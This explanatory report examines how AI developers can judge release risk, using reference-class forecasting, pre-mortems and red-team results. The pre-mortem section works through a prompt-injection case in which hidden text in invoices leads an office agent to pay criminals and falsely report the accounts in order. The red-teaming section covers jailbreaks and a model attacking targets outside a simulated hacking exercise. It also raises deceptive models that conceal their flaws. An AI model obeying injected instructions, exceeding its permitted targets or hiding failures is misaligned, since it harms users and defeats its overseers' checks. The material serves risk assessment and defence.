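Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which updates a forecast during the work based on progress and spending so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. But according to Cantarelli and colleagues, the comparison used a single construction project. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes, from construction projects in general down to office finishing, and the method performed best only when the class closely resembled the project.

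An Australian study of road projects was less favourable. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), as reported by Cantarelli and colleagues, found that combining past outcomes with the usual fixed allowance for surprises gave better estimates than the fixed allowance alone. Planners who estimated the cost of each project's specific risks may have done better still, but only a few projects had used that approach, and they may have been of a different type.

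Research on 420 public buildings in Turkey, also in the review, suggests why both approaches can be right. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate method before architects had designed a building. Once there was a detailed design, other statistical methods did better. For a release decision, this would mean starting from the record of past models and relying on it less as test results on the new model come in.

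A more accurate forecast may not lead to better decisions. Another study in the review looked at 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Using corrected cost estimates would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that proved worth building, and on balance the method did not improve the projects' economic performance. A developer that held models back because similar past cases went badly would also risk holding back sound models.

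The UK uplifts have still not been tested on projects left out of their calculation. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) checked the 2020 update for the transport department and judged the analysis rigorous on the whole, but they could not repeat it because the data were confidential. They recommended calculating uplifts from some of the projects and testing how well those uplifts predicted the rest. They also wanted better evidence for the consultancy's claim that 20 to 30 past projects make an adequate reference class.

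A poor estimate can go uncorrected for a long time. Official guidance had recommended adding 200% to early cost estimates for IT projects, but when Oxford Global Projects collected data on 5,303 of them, the average early overrun was 69%. De Reyck and colleagues suspected that the old figure had never been right. The typical case can also be misleading. Measured against the estimate at final approval, the median IT project had no overrun, but the average overrun was 42% because a minority went badly wrong. A developer that asked only how AI releases usually go would miss the minority that go badly wrong.

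### The Danish signalling programme

In the best-known failure of reference-class forecasting, Denmark's rail agency used the method to budget the replacement of all the country's railway signalling. Parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner in January 2009. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, reports that the agency admitted in November 2015 that the work was harder than expected, and that its chief executive, its chief financial officer and the programme's director resigned soon afterwards. In October 2016 the transport ministry expected a delay of up to three years, according to the national auditor, Rigsrevisionen (2017). The agency's new managers later expected a delay of nine years or more. They also expected to spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner and to scale back the programme's ambitions.

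Themsen concludes that reference-class forecasting did not make the estimate accurate, and doubts that it could have. In Themsen's view, estimates are always produced by people with interests, working with documents and tools. Their biases help turn a project into something whose cost can be estimated, so no technique can remove them.

One project cannot refute a probabilistic method, because a budget with an 80% chance of being sufficient should prove too small one time in five. The Danish managers were also still talking about using up the reserve, not exceeding it, when they extended the schedule and planned to deliver less. So some of the problems were in the schedule and scope, and a cost forecast can look accurate if the project is cut back to fit it. Similarly, an AI developer can report that it launched on the planned date with no safeguard failures because it removed the feature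 likely to cause them. Removing the feature may be sensible, but the original forecast shouldn't then count as accurate.

Park cites Themsen among the method's critics and responds with results from the UK and the US, but doesn't offer another reading of the Danish case. Cantarelli and colleagues address the criticism more directly. They argue that most recent criticism, including the complaint about manipulated estimates, concerns how organisations use the method, not its core logic. That seems correct, but anyone relying on the forecast still has reason to worry, because the people using the method often want the project to go ahead. Themsen's study is most useful as a warning to check who produced the inputs.

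### A release example

In this invented example, developers have released 20 comparable models, and 3 of them needed a rollback or emergency limits within 30 days. The raw failure rate is 15%, but a rate from so few cases is unreliable. A common correction is to start with a uniform prior, treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before seeing the record. After *s* failures in *n* releases, the chance that the next release fails is then (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), as if the record contained one extra failure and one extra success. Here that is 4/22, or about 18%. The underlying rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

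Suppose that 8 of the 20 models were agents that worked for hours without supervision, and that all 3 failures were among those 8. If the new model is also such an agent, the narrower class seems more appropriate, and the estimate becomes 4/10, or 40%. A colleague who wants to launch might reply that the new model has much better safeguards than those agents and is more like the other 12 models, none of which failed. The estimate would then be 1/14, or 7%.

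The next table combines each starting point with the review from the first section, which raises an alarm on 60% of seriously flawed models and 20% of sound ones. For simplicity, a model counts as seriously flawed if its release needs a rollback or emergency limits, and as sound otherwise.

| Chance of a serious flaw | The 12 other models (0 failures) | All 20 models (3 failures) | The 8 agents (3 failures) |
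|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 7% | 18% | 40% |
| After an alarm | 19% | 40% | 67% |
| After a clean result | 4% | 10% | 25% |

A developer might stop a release when the chance of a flaw exceeds 20%. If it uses all 20 models as the reference class, it stops after an alarm and releases after a clean result. If it uses only the 12 reassuring models, it releases even after an alarm, and if it uses only the 8 agents, it stops even after a clean result. Whoever chooses the class can therefore settle the decision before testing starts by picking either smaller class, even if every test is reported accurately.

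### Who chooses the class

Narrower classes often give better forecasts. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, asked 76 project managers which properties make projects similar, then tried different classes on 52 real projects. In their preliminary results, matching projects on one property improved cost forecasts by 1.1 percentage points on average, and matching on five improved them by 3.8. With six properties the gain fell to 3.2, perhaps because each class was too small.

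Narrow classes also make it easy to find patterns that aren't there. In the invented example, all 3 failures would fall among the 8 agents about 5% of the time even if being an agent made no difference. That is fairly good evidence that agents are riskier only if few other splits were tried. Somebody who tries five unrelated ways of dividing the 20 models has about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one split that lopsided by luck. People for and against a launch can both search this way, and may do so sincerely.

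The usual protection against a biased choice of class is to write down the criteria for inclusion before looking at the outcomes. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend clear rules on which projects to include, and a unit independent of the original estimating team to apply the corrections. In a developer's review, someone with no stake in the launch could choose the class months ahead, when nobody knows which choice would favour the next model.

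If two sensible reference classes still give different estimates, averaging the estimates hides the disagreement. Asking why the 3 agents failed is more useful. If they all misused passwords they found on customers' computers, testers can check whether the new model does the same. That test would give direct evidence about the new model, while a count of past releases gives only indirect evidence.

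### What the record leaves out

A developer may not know how many of its competitors' releases went wrong, whereas construction companies and governments know roughly what a finished road cost. Cantarelli and colleagues note that private companies may be reluctant to disclose sensitive data, and companies that sell models have similar reasons not to disclose failures. If only half of the failures in the example had become public, the real count would be 6 in 20, and the estimate would rise from 18% to 32%. A 30-day limit also leaves out harm that takes longer to appear, such as users' growing emotional reliance on a model.

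A list of past releases would also leave out shelved models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released. Released models have already passed a review, so serious flaws are probably less common among them than among models entering review. If a developer starts from the failure rate of released models and then lowers it because the new model passed the same tests, it counts the effect of passing twice. The reference class should therefore include every model that reached review, even though nobody can know how the shelved ones would have behaved in public.

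The method is little use for catastrophes. If none has occurred in 20 releases, the formula gives a 1/22 chance, or about 5%, of one in the next release. Nearly all of that figure comes from the uniform prior, and 20 releases are too few to distinguish a risk of one in 50 from one in 10,000. Reference classes suit failures that happen fairly often, such as rollbacks or users getting around a safeguard. For a risk like help with biological weapons, reviewers have to rely much more on what testers learn about the model itself.

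### When the past is a poor guide

Some models have no close predecessors. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record, and that a reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new. Planners of fusion power plants have this problem because nobody has built one. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to compare these plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. By analogy, a developer could compare the first model to reach a new level of danger with earlier firsts, such as the first models that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. There would be only a handful of these cases, but the developer might learn more from them than from 20 routine updates.

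A reference class can also go out of date while it still looks relevant. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and the forecasters with the best record in world politics had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. In August 2025, Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

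Todd's explanation describes a problem of choosing the reference class. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is reasonable when two classes disagree, but the new trend continued. Todd had also misjudged what counts as an equal step. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is the same distance, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%.

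*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, predicted too much, so the lesson is not simply to expect more. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Past experience was also a good guide on some questions. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this time, and there has been none. The forecasts that were too low also share a cause, the change of trend in 2024, so they are fewer separate failures than they seem.

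These forecasts were about what AI can do, but a release decision also depends on how often reviews miss something. That rate could stay the same as models improve, or it could rise if more capable models get better at hiding their flaws. If it rises, a forecast based on old releases would make the next one look safer than it is. Giving recent releases more weight would help, but the forecast would then rely on even fewer cases.

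Transport planners partly avoid this problem by building reference classes from how far each project's cost departed from its estimate, so an expensive railway can share a class with a cheap one. A developer could do the same with its reviews. If past reviews had typically predicted half as many safeguard failures as users went on to find, the developer could double the prediction for the next model, even if that model was far more capable. The correction would be too small if the reviews' underestimates were getting worse, and the developer could make it only if someone had recorded a numerical prediction before each launch.

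## Running a pre-mortem before launch

A record of past releases can suggest how worried to be about a new model, but little about how that model might fail. In a pre-mortem, the people who know the plan best try to work that out. The exercise takes half a day at most, and managers like it. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, got 278,000 results from a web search on the technique but found only a handful of experiments.

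### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set out the standard version in two magazine pages. It has five steps.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan. For a model, the briefing would cover who gets access, what the model may do for them and which safeguards will be running.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Nobody has to argue that failure is possible, which can look disloyal, because the only task left is to explain it.
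3. For a few minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. The silence stops the most talkative people from steering everyone else.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the leader has recorded them all. If the first speaker read out a whole list, the others might have nothing left to add. A manager who goes first also shows that criticism is welcome.
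5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Without this step, the team has only a list of worries.

The reasons for writing silently and taking turns come mainly from EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide by contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy. The contractors describe the imagined failure vividly, with lawsuits, dismissals and colleagues who avoid each other's eyes in the street. They give the team up to 20 minutes to write and move on when fewer than a fifth are writing at the same time. They also like to invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, and they have the whole team, not just the manager, work out responses to the risks.

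Simply asking for comments often produces none. McDermott (2023) describes attending a class in which Klein gave people time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments about the plan. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events. In one of Klein's own cases, a team member sat silently through a long meeting about software for planning air campaigns. In the pre-mortem, he pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

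EFCOG recommends holding the pre-mortem early, when criticism of the plan is less likely to sound like criticism of a colleague. Kahneman guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan close to adoption would usually lead people to adjust the plan rather than abandon it. If he is right, a developer that waits until the week before launch can expect to change the terms of release but probably not to cancel it. Dickinson proposes repeating the exercise at a project's midpoint. Fourteen business students commented on this idea, but the study did not include a controlled test of it. A developer that releases in stages could repeat the exercise before each widening of access.

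Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, describe running pre-mortems on US defence strategies. They warn that opponents can use the list of imagined failures against a plan, that the list can leak, and that some participants may water the plan down or drag the process out in a futile effort to remove all risk. They therefore ran their pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. A developer that did the same could not later check which of the imagined failures came true, and executives could more easily forget an awkward one. It seems better to keep a written list that omits participants' names.

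### What the 30% figure means

Klein's article reports a 30% gain, based on 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out, the gain was only in the number of reasons people gave. The research does not show that people became better at predicting failure, but EFCOG repeats the figure as a gain of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

It also matters what produced the extra reasons. A leader can ask about a failed launch in at least four ways:

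| | Failure is possible | Failure is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | "This launch might fail in March. Why?" | "This launch will fail in March. Why?" |
| Looking back | "It is April. The launch may have failed. Why?" | "It is April. The launch failed. Why?" |

An ordinary risk meeting uses the question at the top left and a pre-mortem uses the one at the bottom right, so they differ in both certainty and point in time. Mitchell and colleagues attributed the extra reasons to certainty. Stating flatly that the launch failed is therefore probably more important than imagining that it is already April. A leader who softens the statement to "suppose something had gone wrong" removes the part of the method that the evidence supports.

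When an imagined outcome takes place may still affect which causes people think of. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, people imagined themselves or somebody else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. The researchers concluded that distance in time changes how lasting the causes seem. A lasting cause might be a weak safety team, while a temporary one might be a bad week. Counting the reasons people give would miss this difference.

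### Lower confidence

Pre-mortems fairly reliably lower people's confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, gave 178 university students a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a pre-mortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a general critique or served as a control group. According to Collins, confidence fell about twice as much after the pre-mortem as after either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

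Klein invented the technique and helped test it, so later tests without him are useful. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students at Michigan Technological University to evaluate a plan for getting everyone to change their e-mail passwords after a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure differed from the control group, and their confidence fell. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals doing pre-mortems did not differ significantly in confidence, but a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

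None of this shows that the students' judgment improved, because nobody knew how likely either plan was to work. Suppose a team is 90% sure that its model is sound, and a pre-mortem lowers its confidence to 70%. The team's error falls from 30 percentage points to 10 if 60% of such models are sound, but rises from zero to 20 if 90% are.

The drop in confidence may also have little to do with any danger the team has discovered. After people explain why something happened, they find it harder to imagine it not happening, even if they learn that the evidence behind their explanation was fake. Asking the team for many reasons could instead raise confidence, because people judge likelihood partly by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely.

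Research on AI systems shows how to separate a general loss of confidence from better judgment. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked other agents using the same model how likely each solution was to work. The reviewers were far too optimistic. Those using GPT-5.2 Codex expected 73% of solutions to work, but 35% did. Telling reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate made them less confident, as a pre-mortem does, although unlike a pre-mortem it didn't tell them that the solution had failed.

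Since the researchers knew which solutions worked, they could see where confidence had fallen:

| Reviewing model | Drop on working solutions | Drop on failed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |

GPT-5.2 Codex became less confident in successful and failed solutions alike, which made its estimates more accurate only because they had started too high. Subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate would have had much the same effect. The other two models lost more confidence in the failed solutions than in the successful ones, which is what a review needs, but with 100 tasks, both differences could be due to chance. Researchers could run the same analysis on people by giving teams a mix of old plans that had succeeded and failed, without revealing which were which.

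A general loss of confidence can do harm in a release review. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models had a serious flaw, and one developer stopped a release when the chance of a flaw exceeded 20%. If a pre-mortem raised everyone's estimate for every model from 10% to 25%, the developer would hold back all 1,000, including the 900 sound ones. Reviewers should therefore not count a fall in confidence as evidence against a model. They can use the reasons on the list, because they can check them.

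### Better lists and better plans

The most detailed test of those lists is an experiment that Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published in 2016 and that Gallop also described in a thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018). The participants were 101 experienced managers and engineers in teams of four to six. The researchers trained some teams in brainstorming and the others in the pre-mortem, then gave them all the same plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo so that it could detonate near its target instead of having to hit it. Each team had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes.

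A panel of senior academics rated the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as good only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying risks the real planners had missed in the historical case behind the scenario.

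Those missed dangers had caused real-world trouble, so the experiment tested more than what impresses a panel. But its 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, all working on the same plan, which had in fact gone wrong. Assuming failure helps with such a plan. The experiment could not show how often pre-mortem teams would make needless changes to a good one.

Dickinson describes a similar result for auditors, whose work is closer to a release review because they must consider how someone might be misleading them. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) tested 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Those who did a pre-mortem identified more and better fraud risks than those who brainstormed.

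Brainstorming may be a weak baseline, however. Keysor and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people brainstorming in groups produced fewer unique ideas than people working alone. Klein's procedure has everyone write alone first, so some of its advantage could come from that step rather than from imagining failure. Comparing the pre-mortem with another structured method is more informative. At Michigan Technological University, 72 people reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task, using either a pre-mortem or a worst-case scenario exercise. The numbers of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. In a further experiment, 82 people reviewed a complex, unfamiliar plan, and those who did a pre-mortem gave more reasons.

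EFCOG has the largest collection of results from real projects. In 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 in about three hours. Of 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems. That percentage overstates the technique's advantage, because the pre-mortem came first and so collected the obvious risks that any method would have found. The registers also list the risks that managers considered worth recording, whether or not they materialised. Teams found the other 26% only when they later went through the project activity by activity, so a developer that relied on a pre-mortem alone should expect to miss risks that a systematic check would catch.

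### Whether anyone acts differently

The Michigan Tech researchers also tested the technique in the field. In *Premortem light* (2016), small teams of army cadets attempted six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, got stuck on one idea less often, and took no longer overall. The 2016 paper covered 48 cadets, and the completed study covered 52.

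Of these experiments, only this one measured how well people carried out their own plan. Each team was compared with itself, so differences in ability between teams cannot explain the result. But the cadets could change their plan immediately and found out within minutes whether it worked, whereas a developer's staff need permission to change a safeguard and may need weeks to do it.

A much larger set of experiments found no change in behaviour. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) studied 2,345 people online: 937 predicted basketball play-offs, 708 predicted fantasy football results, 615 set health goals and 85 solved anagrams. Some imagined failing and gave reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined succeeding, imagined an outcome without hearing whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Everyone could then try to improve their results, for example by doing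 research or changing a prediction. Those who had imagined failure were less confident, especially compared with those who had imagined success, but were no more likely to act.

They also tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. This may be accurate for basketball predictions, since a fan does not control the game, but it is harder to justify for health goals. People who imagined success more often gave reasons within their control, which suggests that people were protecting their self-image.

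The results may not apply to teams, because the participants worked alone, with no leader to collect their reasons and no colleagues to make sure they followed through on a change of plan. In another study that Dickinson describes, student teams from six university classes took early steps to improve their results. Still, the bias is easy to imagine in a company. Even the examples of imagined failures in Klein's article include a chief executive who retired and a government agency that changed its policy.

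A developer's staff might mostly list causes such as unusually skilled attackers, careless customers and a competitor who forced the pace. All of these could be real causes of failure, but they give the staff nothing to do. For each one, the leader can ask what the team could have done before launch to prevent it or limit the damage. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this follow-up question, but it would at least show which items on the list could change the plan.

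### Pre-mortems written by AI models

A developer could have an AI model write a pre-mortem with plenty of ideas in seconds, but the ideas might not be good. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) cites several studies in which language models asked for AI risks tended to give generic ones, such as privacy or bias, and to overlook harms specific to a given use.

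Asking a model to do a pre-mortem does not seem to improve its forecasts much either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using questions about 100 future events. The pre-mortem prompt was slightly more accurate than a plain request, but the difference could have been due to chance. It also made the models slightly more decisive, moving their forecasts further from 50%, whereas people usually become less confident after a pre-mortem. The prompt seems to have asked models to imagine success as well as failure, which makes it more balanced than Klein's exercise. The models date from 2024, and current ones might respond differently.

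*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict what their own judgment will depend on. The researchers had models forecast the same events repeatedly, about 30 times for each of 15 questions about world affairs and 9 times for each of 59 basketball games. They then looked for cruxes, which are factual questions that the forecasts disagreed on and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. Separately, they asked models to name the cruxes beforehand, using several differently worded prompts.

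The predictions matched the actual cruxes less often than if the items had been shuffled at random between the two lists. Before one basketball game, for example, the model listed free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts differed on matters such as how often one team had forced turnovers in an earlier game.

The research suggests that one AI-written list is a poor guide to what the model would consider important on a second or third attempt. For basketball, the typical number of distinct cruxes rose from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine and showed no sign of levelling off. This does not show that models are bad at foreseeing real failures, because a factor that every forecast treats in the same way is not a crux, even if it decides the game. Because the lists vary, a developer that wants an AI-written pre-mortem should run it many times separately and compare the results,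 much as Klein has people write alone before they share. It should also avoid relying on the model under review, since a deceptive model could leave out the failure that matters most.

The word "pre-mortem" has another meaning in *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which has a model list the possible harms of an answer before giving it. On prompts that test professional ethics, this instruction lowered the average harmfulness of one small model's answers from 3.12 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, as judged by other AI models. The method may make a model safer to release, but it does not examine the release plan.

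### From a failure story to a test

A pre-mortem that yields about 30 reasons leaves a developer with too many to test. EFCOG gives each participant a few sticky notes, say three, to place on the risks that worry them most. Voting works well for dangers that many people understand, but a danger that only one specialist understands may get a single vote. It therefore makes sense to let each specialist put one reason forward for testing regardless of the vote.

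Suppose a developer plans to launch an office agent that reads email and pays invoices. One participant writes: "We withdrew it in the third week. Criminals had hidden instructions in invoices as white text on a white background. The agent changed the suppliers' bank details, paid the criminals and reported that the accounts were in order."

For this to happen, the agent must obey the hidden text, it must have permission to change bank details, and nobody must check the change before the money leaves. The developer can prevent the failure at any of these points. Taking away the permission would do it without any test, but customers want the feature. If the developer would rather keep it, somebody has to find out how often the agent obeys hidden text. The team turns the story into an entry like this:

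| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to check | The agent does not act on instructions hidden in invoices |
| Test | 300 realistic invoices with hidden instructions, in a copy of the product with the same permissions that customers will give it |
| Owner | One named engineer from outside the launch team |
| Date | 2 March, two weeks before the release meeting |
| Result that stops the launch | Two or more payments to changed accounts |
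| What happens then | Launch without the permission, or repair the agent and repeat the test with new invoices |
| No result by the date | Counts as a stop |

A single owner cannot assume that somebody else is doing the work. The date leaves two weeks for a repair. Without the last row, the easiest way to get past a worrying test would be to run out of time for it. The team also sets the stopping result before anyone sees the data, which makes it harder to choose a number that the agent happens to meet.

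Choosing a threshold of two or more failures involves the same trade-off between errors as the release decision. If the agent obeys hidden text at a rate *r*, and each invoice is an independent trial, the chance of no failures in 300 is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. The chance of exactly one is 300 × *r* × (1 − *r*)²⁹⁹. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that the test stops the launch.

| How often the agent obeys | Chance of a stop if one failure is enough | Chance of a stop if it takes two |
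|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 in 50 | over 99% | 98% |

Suppose the developer can tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because banks would catch most of those payments, but not 1 in 100. Stopping after one failure would hold back the tolerable agent about a quarter of the time, while requiring two failures would release the intolerable agent one time in five. A larger test reduces both errors. With 1,000 invoices and a rule of stopping at four failures, the developer would wrongly hold back the tolerable agent about 2% of the time and wrongly release the intolerable one about 1%.

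These percentages assume that the engineer's invoices are as good at fooling the agent as the criminals' are. One person's 300 invoices probably use only a few tricks, and an agent that resists all of them may still fall for one the engineer never thought of.

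## Testing the model with a red team and reading the result

Developers use red teams to find attacks that a single engineer would miss. Some red teams attack the model and others attack the launch plan, since a flaw in either can make the launch fail. For example, a model might resist every attack in testing, but a criminal with a convincing website could still get the less restricted version meant for security companies.

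### Red teams that attack a plan

For decades, armies and intelligence agencies have used red teams to test plans. The evidence that this improves decisions comes mostly from case histories, and the best-known cases support different conclusions.

In 2002 the US military held a large war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, or red team, sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack near the start. The attack exposed a weakness, but the organisers put the ships back, partly because thousands of troops still had training to do, and carried on as if it had not happened. They also restricted what the red team could try, and Van Riper gave up the command in protest.

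A red team can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. The panel's members already took a hard line on the Soviet Union, and later evidence showed that they had exaggerated several Soviet weapons programmes.

In 2011 a fresh group of analysts reviewed the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and they were less confident than the lead analysts. President Obama ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there. The fresh group's doubts may still have been reasonable, since something with a 50% chance happens half the time.

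People remember these cases because the stakes were high, and nobody knows what the same leaders would have decided without a red team. The nearest controlled evidence comes from experiments on devil's advocates, who do a similar job on a smaller scale. A developer that asks a red team to attack its launch plan is therefore relying mostly on the idea's plausibility. Still, a trial takes little effort. For example, two employees from outside the launch team could spend a week applying for trusted access under invented company names. Team B is a reason to pick people who don't all share one view, and Millennium Challenge is a reason to agree beforehand what happens if the red team wins.

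### What surveys of model red teams found

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's help. Researchers disagree about what this testing should cover and how to judge it, which adds to the suspicion that some of it is for show. Michael Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 survey whether red teaming was a silver bullet or security theatre, and they found that it generally lacked structure.

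In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 were automated. Some teams had thirty minutes and others had two weeks. Some organisers told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and supplied a list of categories with criteria for each. Two teams nominally testing the same model for the same harm may receive instructions that have almost nothing in common.

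The researchers then measured how much the instructions matter. They took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and aimed them at five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Only the instructions and the target varied. Naming a broad harm, such as physical harm, or a very specific one produced more successful attacks than naming something in between. Including examples in the instructions also produced more successful attacks, while defining the harm produced fewer. A developer could lower its count of successful attacks by adding a careful definition, without making the model any safer. The attackers were AI models, though, and human testers may respond to instructions differently.

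That makes it risky to compare success rates from different exercises, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that such comparisons need much more care. It also points out that many exercises are meant as existence proofs rather than measurements. One example is enough to show that a model can fail in a certain way, but a team that finds no example hasn't shown that there isn't one.

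### Who tests and what they can see

Testers understand red teaming differently depending on where they work. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms described it as a simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while a risk management expert compared it to moderating online content. Teams with such different ideas will probably look for different failures. Employees who red-team models tend to know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, so they may miss harms that only a lawyer or a speaker of another language would notice.

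Employees have access that outsiders lack. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its internal testers could read the model's chain of thought and the company's safeguard policies. They also had a lot of computing power. One part of the automated attacks used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. Four private companies tested the model through an interface that showed them which safeguard layer had blocked a request. OpenAI had worked with such companies over several launches and presents this as a strength, since they know its policies and can refine their attacks. But they also have an interest in keeping OpenAI as a customer. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute doesn't have that commercial interest, but it still depends on developers to give it models before release.

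The testers of Astra came back with very different results:

| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal red team | Ways past the safeguards, with full access | Some new ways to get forbidden hacking help, which OpenAI then worked to block |
| Four private companies | Ways past the safeguards, with partial access | Nothing that met OpenAI's criteria |
| SecureBio | Requests for dangerous biological help | The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused |
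| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI | Honesty and sabotage | Low rates of misbehaviour, which Apollo considered weak evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Very hard hacking exercises in a simulation | Attacks on targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs |

The companies' lack of findings depends on what OpenAI counted as a finding. OpenAI first assessed whether an attack got the model to break its policies more widely, then whether the model was still capable enough to be useful to an attacker. This filter is sensible because an attack that leaves the model confused does little harm. But the companies may still have found many smaller failures that did not meet these criteria, and OpenAI does not report how many.

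The institute's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's test, Astra never took a forbidden shortcut. In a closely related test, the institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software projects unrelated to the exercise in 12% of runs, but in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Both teams may have measured correctly, since Astra seems to respect a boundary in one setting and not in another. A decision-maker who had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought the problem was solved.

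Teams also differ in how hard they try. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal one works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that somebody found one for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks. Both results can be true, since that jailbreak may have taken more money or a better idea, and FAR.AI's result doesn't prove that the model was safe.

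### Days and versions

Apollo had access to Astra for three days, but had fast access with the chain of thought visible for only two of them. It gave the short testing period as one reason not to draw strong conclusions from the low rates it found. Automated tests can run quickly, but *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that expert red teaming takes longer because people have to work through complex scenarios. A team with three days will mostly try attacks it already knows.

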